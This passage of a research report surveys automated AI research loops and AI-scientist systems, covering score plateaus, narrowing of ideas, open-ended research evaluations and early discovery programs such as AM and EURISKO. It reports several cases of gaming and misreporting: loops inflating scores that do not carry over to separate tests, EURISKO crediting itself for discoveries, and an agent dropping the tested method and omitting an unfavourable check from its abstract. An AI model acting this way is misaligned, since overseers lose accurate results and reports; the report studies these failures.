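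Newer models can raise the level at which a loop flattens. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The starting code and correctness checks are the same each time, so the comparison between models is fair, but it is weak evidence of what a person could reach in a month. The test also doesn't compare the early and late parts of one run, so it can't show whether a loop that keeps the same model would stall.

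### Where single runs level off

Within a run, scores usually rise quickly and then flatten. Bäuerle and colleagues saw this in most of their AlphaEvolve graphs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of similar systems on 16 mathematics and programming tasks and called the typical pattern "jackpot-then-flat".

Their records of individual edits suggest that narrowing is partly the cause. The language models mostly tuned numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines of code added during a run were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same run.

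Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for ten weeks as it ran about 100 experiments on an unusual design for an image-recognition network. The first change it kept, adding a standard component that the design lacked, raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, about 80% of the total gain on the first set of images. The agent kept four of its first six changes and five of the next seven, but only six of the 29 after that.

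The researchers then gave the agent access to research papers and permission to change the code as well as the settings. The share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, the agent kept 38% of its changes, and accuracy went from 95.1% to 96.6%. The language model was the same as before, so the loop had caused the plateau, not the problem. It's less clear which of the researchers' changes helped, because they made several at once, and no second run tested whether the agent would have got past the plateau without them.

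Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the rule that decides which changes to keep, but the agent contributed too. A loop that discards everything that lowers the score can get stuck, like the maze robot in a dead end. In the final phase, on a much larger set of images, the agent wrote itself notes to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another small variation. The loop kept two of 18 changes in that phase and gained 0.26 points.

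In these cases the loops mostly stopped improving. A loop can also fail while its score rises. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored some of their programs on private tests that the systems had never seen. On one programming problem, a system had raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

### Different lines, the same idea

The most direct evidence on narrowing comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*. They ran loops like Karpathy's for 500 iterations on four tasks: training a small language model for five minutes, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, fine-tuning one on school mathematics problems, and rewriting the prompts of a model whose parameters stayed fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits in the main experiments. They ran each set-up with three random seeds, or five for the first task.

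They measured the variety of edits as well as their number. For surface variety, they measured how many characters would have to change to turn each of the last 20 accepted edits into another. For variety of ideas, they turned a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose into a vector and grouped the vectors that lay close together. They counted each group still gaining members as a live idea. They also sorted edits into nine categories chosen before the runs began, such as architecture, data and optimiser settings.

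Surface variety stayed almost constant over the 500 iterations, while the number of live ideas fell by 50 to 70%. The nine categories show the same decline. Their spread is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of recent edits in category *c*. On the instruction task, *H* fell from 1.76 at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300. Taking the exponential of each gives the equivalent of about six equally common categories at first and about three later on.

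On the pretraining task, the agent made a mix of changes to the optimiser, the architecture and the data in the first 50 or so iterations. By iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule, often by tiny amounts, such as lengthening a warm-up from 200 steps to 220. A person who checked only that the agent was editing different lines would have missed this narrowing.

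He and colleagues then asked how much of the improvement was real. They define a faithfulness ratio, the gain on separate tests divided by the gain on the score inside the loop. On the pretraining task, the loop reduced its own validation loss by 0.142. The separate tests used two other collections of text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It fell from 45.6 to 43.0 on one and from 28.8 to 27.2 on the other. The logarithms of those two ratios put the reductions on the same scale as the loss, and they average 0.058. The faithfulness ratio is therefore

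0.058 / 0.142 ≈ 0.41,

so about 59% of the apparent gain did not carry over. Across the four tasks, the loops overstated their gains by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

To check whether the separate tests measured something other than what the loop's score measured, He and colleagues applied 12 changes that researchers already knew to be good. These had an average ratio of 0.93, while eight changes designed only to exploit the score averaged 0.11. They also ran a version that picked edits at random from 200 the language model had written at the start. Its ratios were 0.74 to 0.81, but it gained only about half as much on the loop's own score.

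Multiplying each average gain by its ratio gives a rough estimate of the real improvement after 300 iterations:

| Task | Ordinary loop, own score | Ordinary loop, separate tests | Random edits, separate tests | Loop with the remedy, separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
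| Prompts (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

The ordinary loops kept improving, even on the separate tests. But they did only slightly better on those tests than random choice from a list of early ideas. Most of what the agent gained by learning from its results was improvement on the fixed score rather than on the separate tests.

Longer runs seem to make this worse. In a single run of 1,000 iterations on the instruction task, the ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.31. The loop's own gain would have had to grow by almost half after iteration 300 for the real gain to stay the same.

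He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to three effects that reinforce each other. Language models' training data contains far more about learning rates than about unusual loss functions, so they propose learning-rate changes more often. Small adjustments also pass the keep-or-discard test more reliably than bold ones. The model then sees the list of accepted edits and proposes more like them. Raising the randomness of the model's output barely helped, and the same narrowing appeared with two other language models and a different coding agent.

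### Restoring the variety

Their remedy, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling, makes three changes. The language model writes several candidate edits at each step, and the system favours categories that have been rare lately. At the standard setting, each category's weight is 1/*p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is its share of recent edits, so a category that made up half of them gets a weight of 2 and one that made up a tenth gets 10. The system also stores its last 200 accepted edits and rejects any candidate whose description is too similar to one of them. Finally, every ten iterations it compares the loop's gain with the gain on separate tests and returns to an earlier version of the code if the gap is too large, which happened about three times per run.

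The faithfulness ratio rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on average, and the loss of live ideas between the early and late parts of a run fell from 68% to 21%. The loop's own score improved almost as much as before. The system uses the separate tests to decide when to go back, so He and colleagues also scored the final results on further tests that no part of the system had used. The ratio on those tests rose from 0.41 to 0.74. The remedy appears to have nearly doubled the real gain (last column of the table), so the ordinary loop had narrowed while there were still worthwhile ideas to find.

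The parts of the remedy did different jobs:

| Version | Faithfulness ratio | Loss of live ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 0.44 | 68% |
| Separate tests only | 0.67 | 55% |
| Category weights and memory only | 0.71 | 28% |
| All three | 0.79 | 21% |

An outside score made the gains more genuine but did little to stop the narrowing. Encouraging variety helped with both, without any outside score.

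No person chose an experiment in any of these versions, but people did choose the categories and the separate tests. A good second test may be hard to find in a field with fewer benchmarks than language modelling. The study used small models and runs of at most 1,000 iterations. It shows that a simple change can delay this kind of stall for a few hundred experiments, but not that a loop could continue for years.

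### A store of one researcher's preferences

None of these fixes helps the agent judge which ideas are interesting. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tried to address this by recording one researcher's taste. They used their loop to study how a simulated four-legged robot could learn to cross a room full of obstacles, with a fixed score that gave extra weight to crowded rooms. An earlier version of the loop had kept refining its current best design. They call this drift, but it is what this report calls narrowing.

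Before each experiment, the new loop had to write down a prediction and the result that would prove it wrong, and it could not edit either afterwards. One version also consulted "kkanbu", a store of the researcher's preferences and habits of reasoning, whenever it decided what to read, try or investigate next. The other version did not use kkanbu. Both worked on the same eleven lines of research.

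Neither loop went back to refining its best design. The loop with the store disproved 20 of its 27 completed hypotheses, and the loop without it disproved 19 of 27. The loop without the store got the highest score from training alone, 90.96. It had found that its robots never sidestepped because the expert they copied never did, so it changed the expert. The loop with the store got the highest score overall, 92.43, by adding a filter that slows an already trained robot when it is about to hit something. The filter raised that robot's score by 4.89 points, but the loop had picked the best of five filter settings using the same test that produced the final score.

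The store did change which directions the loop explored. Five of the 45 experiments in the loop with the store adapted a robot after training, compared with none of the 34 in the loop without it. But adaptation after training was one of four directions listed in the researcher's profile, so the difference is better evidence that the loop followed the profile than that those directions were well chosen. The loop without the store also wasted effort. Seven of its lines of research separately reached the same diagnosis of the expert before one of them acted on it, and a shared notebook might have prevented this without drawing on anyone's taste.

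One such case is weak evidence about whether loops need human taste. A different researcher operated each version, so differences between the operators could explain some of the results. Both versions also followed rules that already reflected much of the same researcher's taste, including the demand for explanations and the extra weight on crowded rooms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The comparison does suggest that a loop with rules like these can avoid narrowing without consulting anyone's preferences at each step. Measuring the effect of taste itself would require a version without those rules, the same operators for every version, and the preferences of several researchers who disagree.

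## AI scientists with an open question or none

An agent with a fixed score can tell after every experiment whether it has made progress. An open-ended research task has no agreed score, so the agent must judge whether a result matters and whether to carry on. In some tests of open-ended research, researchers gave agents a specific question but no score. In others they gave only a research area, and in one short run not even that.

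### What people still chose in The AI Scientist

The best-known early system, Sakana's The AI Scientist, relied on people the most. It worked in a subfield that its user had picked and ran experiments by editing code templates that people had prepared. Its second version dropped the templates and explored a branching tree of experiments instead. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

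Trehan and Chopra (2026) report in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that researchers picked 3 promising ideas from 40 that the system generated. Rejecting the other 37 is a large part of choosing a problem, so the successful paper is weak evidence that the system could have chosen for itself.

Trehan and Chopra made four attempts with simpler tools. They picked three subfields of machine learning, and an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers. They chose the final four ideas after asking the researchers who wrote the source papers whether each idea was good and feasible. Claude models then wrote the code and drafted the papers.

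Three of the four attempts failed. In one, the coding agent hit time limits when training had reached only 1% of its planned steps, and it replaced the new method with a simpler standard one, which removed the idea being tested. The agents also went ahead with a comparison when the baseline was performing 95% below its published level, so the result was meaningless. The fourth attempt produced a paper showing how one way of detecting attacks on language models fails. The paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. However, a person had to point out that some of the experiment's output was degenerate.

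The models were from 2025, and four ideas are too few to estimate a failure rate. Later agents overcame many of the engineering problems, so it is easier to see how well they choose what to do.

### A question without a score

Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts are based on a test that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, without the findings. The papers' authors then graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

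They avoided ordinary blind review because developers can announce acceptances and leave out rejections, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two separate committees review submissions, the results implied that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, before the right answers for that data are known. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for GPUs, and web access.

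The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with. One agent also found that training a model on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly, a small result that interested the researchers.

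Both papers still got clear rejections. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the personality paper's originality. The authors complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and prose so dense that they struggled to work out what the agent had done.

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and identified five failures. The first was poor judgement about what good research requires. The agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated a negative result as settled. In the alarm project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the human paper's lead author, confirmed from experience that those signals fail,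 but called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy.

The second failure was a lack of creativity once the first ideas had failed. A reviewing agent raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The research agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, one of the graders, said that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

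In a related failure, the agents reran individual experiments but never abandoned a whole approach and started again. The agent on the alarm project ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and didn't fundamentally change direction in the more than 100 hours it had left. Both agents also misjudged their resources and finished with over half of their model credit unspent. Finally, they lost track of instructions. The agent on the personality project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

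This stall differs from the plateaus of fixed-score loops. The agents kept working, and their reports were mostly honest, but they gave up their ambitious ideas early and spent the remaining days making a modest negative result more thorough. The test may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and did not allow agents to report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check whether the framework running the agents had caused the poor results. The new run improved on the earlier work by finding a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

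Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. One member of the core research team co-authored the human alarm paper. The team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* invites people who disagree to join later tests. These biases could plausibly move a grade from 3 to 2, but they probably don't explain the failures in the logs, several of which the agents' own reviewers also noticed.

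### Recovering withheld findings

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports much better results from models of about the same strength. Its system, Station, simulates a small research community. Six agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, choose their own lines of research, run experiments, write to each other and publish in a shared archive. A run lasts 300 "ticks", and each agent takes one turn per tick.

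Du and Chung took questions from three papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation. They gave the agents the question and the materials to study it, but no results and no web access:

- Does a network trained to solve a box-pushing puzzle form internal plans, and do those plans guide its moves?
- Do a language model's outputs have a simple, "low-rank" structure, in which a few underlying patterns account for most of the variation?
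- How does a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one step at a time, represent when something happened and later forget it?

Before the runs, each paper's main findings were divided into 10 to 12 claims. A claim counted as rediscovered only if the final report stated it and backed it with experimental evidence. GPT-5.5 scored the reports, and its judgements matched those of one of the puzzle paper's authors in 64 of 66 cases. The comparison systems had at least as much time to run experiments.

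| Task | Station | Codex with several agents | The AI Scientist, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure of model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory over time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The last column gives a range because Du and Chung ran The AI Scientist with three different models.

Station did best on findings that an agent could reach early. On the second task, it recovered every claim about the basic structure but only 18.5% of the claims about its uses, such as predicting the model's response to one text from its responses to others. In the puzzle task, the agents found the network's plans but missed that it builds them both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

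The scores also leveled off early. After 100 ticks Station had recovered an average of 61.2% of the claims, and the next 200 ticks added only 1.5 points, although the agents roughly doubled the amount of text they produced. The agents may have found other worthwhile things that the score missed, since it counts only what the human papers contain. But the claims they missed were often the deeper ones, which suggests that more time alone would not have produced them.

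### Asking what a human researcher would value

Du and Chung attribute part of the difficulty to the streetlight effect, in which agents with no objective standard of value can take up an easier question and then convince themselves that it is important. The clearest example was the memory task. It had no official score, and the agents often worked on improving how well a small network remembered, which they could measure, and neglected the question of how the network represents time and forgets. They recovered only 7.4% of the claims about forgetting in nonlinear networks.

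Station has two mechanisms to counter this. In the first, one agent becomes the Supervisor, and the others must send it a proposal explaining why a serious human researcher would care about their direction, then stay with that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor may refuse a change of plan but may not suggest topics. The second, Meta Reflection, interrupts each agent every 50 ticks. GPT-5.5 takes over, whichever model the agent normally uses, and reviews the agent's recent work as an outside human expert would. Depending on the prompt, it considers whether an expert would find the ideas interesting, whether the agent is changing direction too quickly, or whether the agent is stuck making small variations.

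In one case, an agent was studying how the puzzle-solving network tracks walls, which never move. After the reflection showed that this had little to do with planning, the agent applied the same method to the boxes.

When Du and Chung removed both the questions about human interest and the rule against giving up, the share of claims recovered on the puzzle task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project shortened from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. The largest loss was in experiments that changed the network's plans to see whether its behaviour followed, and these depend on earlier discoveries. Du and Chung tested this on one task and removed both mechanisms together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

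Even the reduced version did far better than the best comparison system, at 19.2%. Most of Station's lead on that task therefore came from something else. It may have been the mixture of models, the shared archive or the freedom to pursue several directions at once, but Du and Chung don't claim to know which.

The prompts are also limited because they use a model's idea of what people value, much as OMNI did when it chose tasks for a game-playing agent. They told the agents to think like an expert in the field. Du and Chung asked an author of the puzzle paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and the author found most of them uninteresting. Three-quarters scored only 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for concentrating on minor details.

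Station's headline figure also warrants some caution. The puzzle paper appeared in April 2025, before some but not all of the models' training cutoffs, so some of the agents may have seen its findings in training. The models recovered few of those findings when prompted directly, so simple recall is an unlikely explanation. Chung, one of the system's designers, also co-authored the paper and so knew the answers. More fundamentally, the question was a very good one, since it had already led to an outstanding paper. People had chosen it, supplied a trained network to study, and shown in the paper that there was something to find.

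Two other tasks were not based on such a paper. In one, the agents studied how a language model that likes cats can pass the preference to another model through lists of numbers. They found that the transfer first strengthened and then weakened as the number of adjustable parameters in the fine-tuning grew, which other researchers reported at about the same time. They also found that restricting the training to the model's early layers restored the effect, which Du and Chung believe is new. They confirmed this with five animals. For eagles, in one setting, the preference rose from about 3% to 65%. Later work showed that the rise and fall disappears with better-tuned learning rates and enough data, so the agents and the other researchers had made a real observation, but apparently not found a general law. People had suggested the general directions and looked through the results for interesting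 ones, so this was not yet a loop that judges its own discoveries.

### When the agent writes the question

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories set only the topics and budgets for 936 agents. The agents wrote studies, reviewed each other's work and founded their own journal. Maier concludes that they checked results reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas.

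Fujimura went further and also left out the topic, at least at first. Over 13 development runs, Fujimura changed the instructions and recorded which questions the agents considered and which they chose. In the first run, the instructions set no research area and gave no procedure for choosing one. The agent listed two candidate questions and picked a version of the birthday problem (how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday) in which some birthdays are more common than others. It had three hours but finished in about 12 minutes.

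That was a single run, and telling the agent to look further might have helped. But Kirgis and colleagues saw similar haste in an agent that stopped long before its resources ran out because it considered a modest answer good enough.

Later runs had an area, and small changes to how the instructions described it went along with large changes in what the agents proposed. Four of the runs show the range:

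| Run | What the instructions set | Model | What most candidates were about | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No area | GPT-6 Sol | Mathematics (2 of 2) | Unequal birthdays |
| 6 | Computer science, for future AI researchers to read | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI behaviour and research practice (16 of 19) | Whether AI agents check welcome results less |
| 9 | Computer science, for people in the field to read | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer systems (11 of 15) | Ranking search results |
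| 11 | Any field, with a hint about societal problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Chemicals in drinking water |

In the tenth run, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The run's instructions had set similar limits, and the agent seems to have taken these problems from its own working conditions.

For the eleventh run, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting themes such as using open data to discover or help solve societal problems. Of the 15 candidates, 14 were about societal problems, while the two previous runs had proposed none with the same model. The same revision also named different readers and told the agent not to derive topics from its resource limits, so the added sentence may not account for all of the difference. Fujimura does not describe the change as giving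 the agent more freedom, because the hint replaced one area with another.

Choosing the area therefore took a person very little effort but greatly influenced the research. It also seems easy to do by accident, because anyone who writes instructions for a research agent has to mention something, and the agent may treat an example as an assignment.

### Five runs, one satellite

Fujimura then froze the system and reported five complete runs, in which no person gave any advice on the research. GPT-6.1 Sol did the research. It had 12 hours to write a first draft and a laptop for its calculations. Under the procedure, it had to list at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024, work out what each made possible, and look outside computer science for people who could use that ability to make a decision. It then wrote at least a dozen questions, checked them for known faults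 and scored them. GPT-6 Astra criticised the best five, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the finished draft by rerunning the study.

The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage. Each of the five runs produced a complete paper, and the reviewer could reproduce the reported numbers in every first draft.

Their final choices were much less varied. Four of the five studies used AlphaEarth, which summarises a year of satellite observations of each place as a list of numbers. An AI weather model also appeared on all five lists of technologies. Every time, the first idea the agent wrote down was about heat. The last two studies used the same inventory of American wetlands.

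Part of this came from the procedure, which favoured recent technologies with public outputs and problems with public data for checking the answer. Only a few well-documented resources meet both conditions. In the final run, the second-highest-scoring idea was to test whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped the idea because it couldn't get the model. That was sensible, but a person might have emailed the developers. A rule that discards ideas whose materials are not immediately available biases the search towards what is easy to study, which is known as the streetlight effect.

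Two AI reviewers outside the system, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then read each final paper twice. Gemini's overall scores averaged 5.4 out of 10, and Muse's averaged 4.1. Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop. Muse gave that rating in three of its ten reviews and a borderline rating in the other seven, and it never rated a paper good enough for the main programme of a leading conference. Both scored the papers higher for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) than for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). Of the 20 reviews, 19 described the main answer as partly predictable from the design.

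The papers' contents fit that description. In one, revisiting the same fields gave better estimates of crop change than visiting new ones, but predicting no change did better still. In another, much of the result followed from the mathematics of the forecasts. In the last, shuffled satellite data changed the results about as much as the real data did. The agent ran that check itself but left its implications out of the abstract until the reviewer objected.

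This looks like mild drift. The work was competent and reproducible, but the agents had trouble finding questions whose answers would surprise anyone. No human has evaluated the papers yet, and Fujimura did not calibrate the AI reviewers against human decisions. There is also no comparison with five papers a person might write in 12 hours on a laptop, and those could easily be no more original.

Each of the five runs started afresh, so the repetition shows what the agent tends to choose first, but not what it would choose after several studies. A loop with a record of its earlier studies might move on from satellite data after one or two, perhaps to the next most convenient dataset. Nobody has run this system with a memory for long enough to find out.

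People did not give the agent a question, but they influenced its choice more than the one or two sentences about the area suggest. The instructions ran to about 7,300 words, with another 2,400 on how to form a question, and Fujimura had revised them in response to faults in earlier runs. They included a preference for questions with impact, novelty and an unpredictable answer, and a list of the types of study to avoid.

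### Why the results differ

Kirgis and colleagues and Du and Chung seem to disagree about what the same generation of models can do, partly because the work was graded differently. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both rejected papers and also powered two of Station's six agents. Du and Chung gave credit for each separate finding, and nobody reviewed Station's reports as conference papers. A report on the structure of model outputs could score 70% while missing most of the structure's uses, and a reviewer might well reject such a paper as insignificant.

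The tasks also differed. Station's agents received a trained network, or a set-up for training one, and had to discover how it worked. The agent on the alarm project had to invent a method that beat existing ones, with no guarantee that its first few ideas could work.

The two studies largely agree on what went wrong. Agents began with sensible hypotheses, then abandoned hard directions too soon or failed to build on what they had found. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to spend 48 hours exploring, but let a second agent end the period early. Station had a separate agent to enforce the commitment, with instructions to refuse almost every request to change direction. This probably explains some of Station's success, and it is encouraging for anyone who wants to run loops without people, because an agent can enforce patience without knowing which problems are important.

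Fujimura's agent was a newer model with a different weakness. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 scientific problems, with a score to measure progress. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the established expert solution on 81% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 86%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. When given a similar amount of time but no question, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote papers that AI reviewers rated around workshop level. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that choosing a question had become a greater limitation than carrying out the work.

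Stronger models have appeared since most of these studies, so the results could already be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their evaluation with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They could not test Fable 5 properly the first time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. No rerun seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

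The closest substitute is *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested nine agents, including those three models. Each agent wrote a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences and had to work out the direction itself. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions for success.

That zero is weaker evidence about problem choice than it seems. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrong numbers in these papers, GPT-6 Astra graded each paper in three stages, and a paper had to satisfy every criterion in a stage to pass it. The first stage covers research integrity, for example whether the reported numbers match the recorded results and whether the code does what the paper describes. Only 21 papers passed it. Most of the agents therefore failed before the grader considered scientific merit, and a single wrong number could be enough to fail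 a paper. Fujimura's system avoided many such errors by having another model rerun the study, so a similar check might help more papers pass the first stage without improving their ideas.

The newest models also had trouble with the open-ended part of research in other recent tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a new evaluation by Epoch AI. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

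## Mathematics: solving problems and posing them

When an AI scientist writes a weak paper, it can be hard to tell whether it chose a poor question or investigated a good one badly. The two are easier to separate in mathematics, because a proof checker removes nearly all doubt about whether an answer is right. By late 2026 AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled dozens of other well-known problems. Programs that try to pose such problems have existed since the 1970s, but their record is much more mixed.

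### AM and its agenda

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, was designed to find concepts and conjectures worth a mathematician's attention. It was given no theorems to prove and could not prove any. It started with about 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept was a record with slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most slots began empty.

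AM kept an agenda of small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and always did the one with the highest priority. Lenat calculated the priority as

worth = √(Σ *Rᵢ*²) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*),

where the *Rᵢ* are ratings of the reasons for doing the task, *A* is the worth of that kind of action, *F* the worth of the slot to fill and *C* the worth of the concept. A new reason for an old task raised its priority, so AM gave more time to concepts that it had reached from several directions.

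AM's heuristics gave it reasons to pursue some concepts over others. AM loosened its test for whether two lists were equal until only their lengths mattered, which gave it the natural numbers, and then moved on to addition, multiplication and the divisors of a number. One heuristic was to look at the inputs that give an operation its extreme values, so AM collected numbers with very few divisors. Numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes, and AM found that those with exactly three were all squares of primes. This unexpected connection led AM to rate primes as more interesting. It then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

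AM also looked at the other extreme, numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat had not met these before, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915. That a great mathematician had independently found the same numbers interesting is encouraging evidence that AM could select interesting concepts, but the rediscovery added nothing new to mathematics.

After this, AM produced little more of interest. Its later concepts were further and further from sets, and its heuristics, which were written for sets, were of little use with them. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so its criteria for what was interesting never developed.

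### EURISKO and a diagnosis

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could alter and rate them. Its best-known success was in a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets under a fixed budget. Fleets designed with EURISKO won the American championship in 1981 and 1982.

EURISKO had plenty of human help. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes reviewing its results after about every 12 hours of computing, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. The program also found ways to exploit its own ratings. One heuristic looked for valuable new discoveries and added its own name to the list of their discoverers, which raised its worth even though it had contributed nothing. Someone had to read the output to notice this early case of drift.

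Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, traced much of AM's success to its programming language, LISP. AM stored each concept as a short LISP program and created new concepts by making small changes to the code. LISP is built from lists and functions, so it is close to elementary mathematics, and a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful concept. As the definitions grew longer, fewer changes produced anything useful. The same method failed almost completely on heuristics, which took far more code, until Lenat split them into many small slots that EURISKO could change separately.

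POET stalled for a similar reason, when it had used up the obstacle courses that its designers' encoding could describe. AM's case is harder to interpret. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* that the thesis on AM did not describe the program accurately enough to show how much the general heuristics had contributed to its results.

Language models mostly avoid the problem that Lenat and Brown identified. A current model asked to vary a theorem usually writes another meaningful statement, however long the original was. It is still hard to tell which of the meaningful statements deserve attention, which was AM's other problem.

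### Conjectures that people took up

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz began at the University of Houston in the 1980s, had more influence on mathematicians than AM. It made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It stored a collection of graphs with many numerical properties of each, and proposed inequalities between those properties that held for every graph in the collection.

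Most such inequalities are dull, so Fajtlowicz added a test that he called the Dalmatian heuristic. Suppose the program already has upper bounds *f*₁, …, *fₘ* for some property *α*. It keeps a new bound *f* only if *α*(*G*) ≤ *f*(*G*) for every stored graph *G*, and if, for at least one stored graph,

*f*(*G*) < min(*f*₁(*G*), …, *fₘ*(*G*)).

A new conjecture therefore has to give a tighter bound for at least one stored graph than all the earlier ones do. When the existing bounds are exact for every stored graph, no new bound can pass, and the program stops. If a mathematician then finds a counterexample to one of the conjectures, adding that graph to the collection starts the program again.

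One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected graph never exceeds its independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Other mathematicians, including Paul Erdős, worked on other conjectures. So a program could produce conjectures worth a paper decades before language models, with little more than a database and a rule against redundancy. But Fajtlowicz chose the properties and decided which conjectures to circulate, and the program worked only in graph theory.

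Simon Colton's program HR, from the 1990s, worked more like AM. It invented "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 9 has three divisors and is divisible by 3. Colton published results about them and then learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990.

Later successes divided the work differently. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing Mathematics by Guiding Human Intuition with AI*, studied knots, which mathematicians describe with both algebraic and geometric quantities. The mathematicians on the team suspected that the two kinds were related. They trained a neural network to predict one algebraic quantity, the signature σ, from the geometric ones, and then checked which inputs the network relied on. Three mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope"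 of a knot *K*, and conjectured that

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂,

where vol(*K*) is the volume of the space around the knot and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. This was false, but they found the counterexamples and proved a corrected version with one more geometric term.

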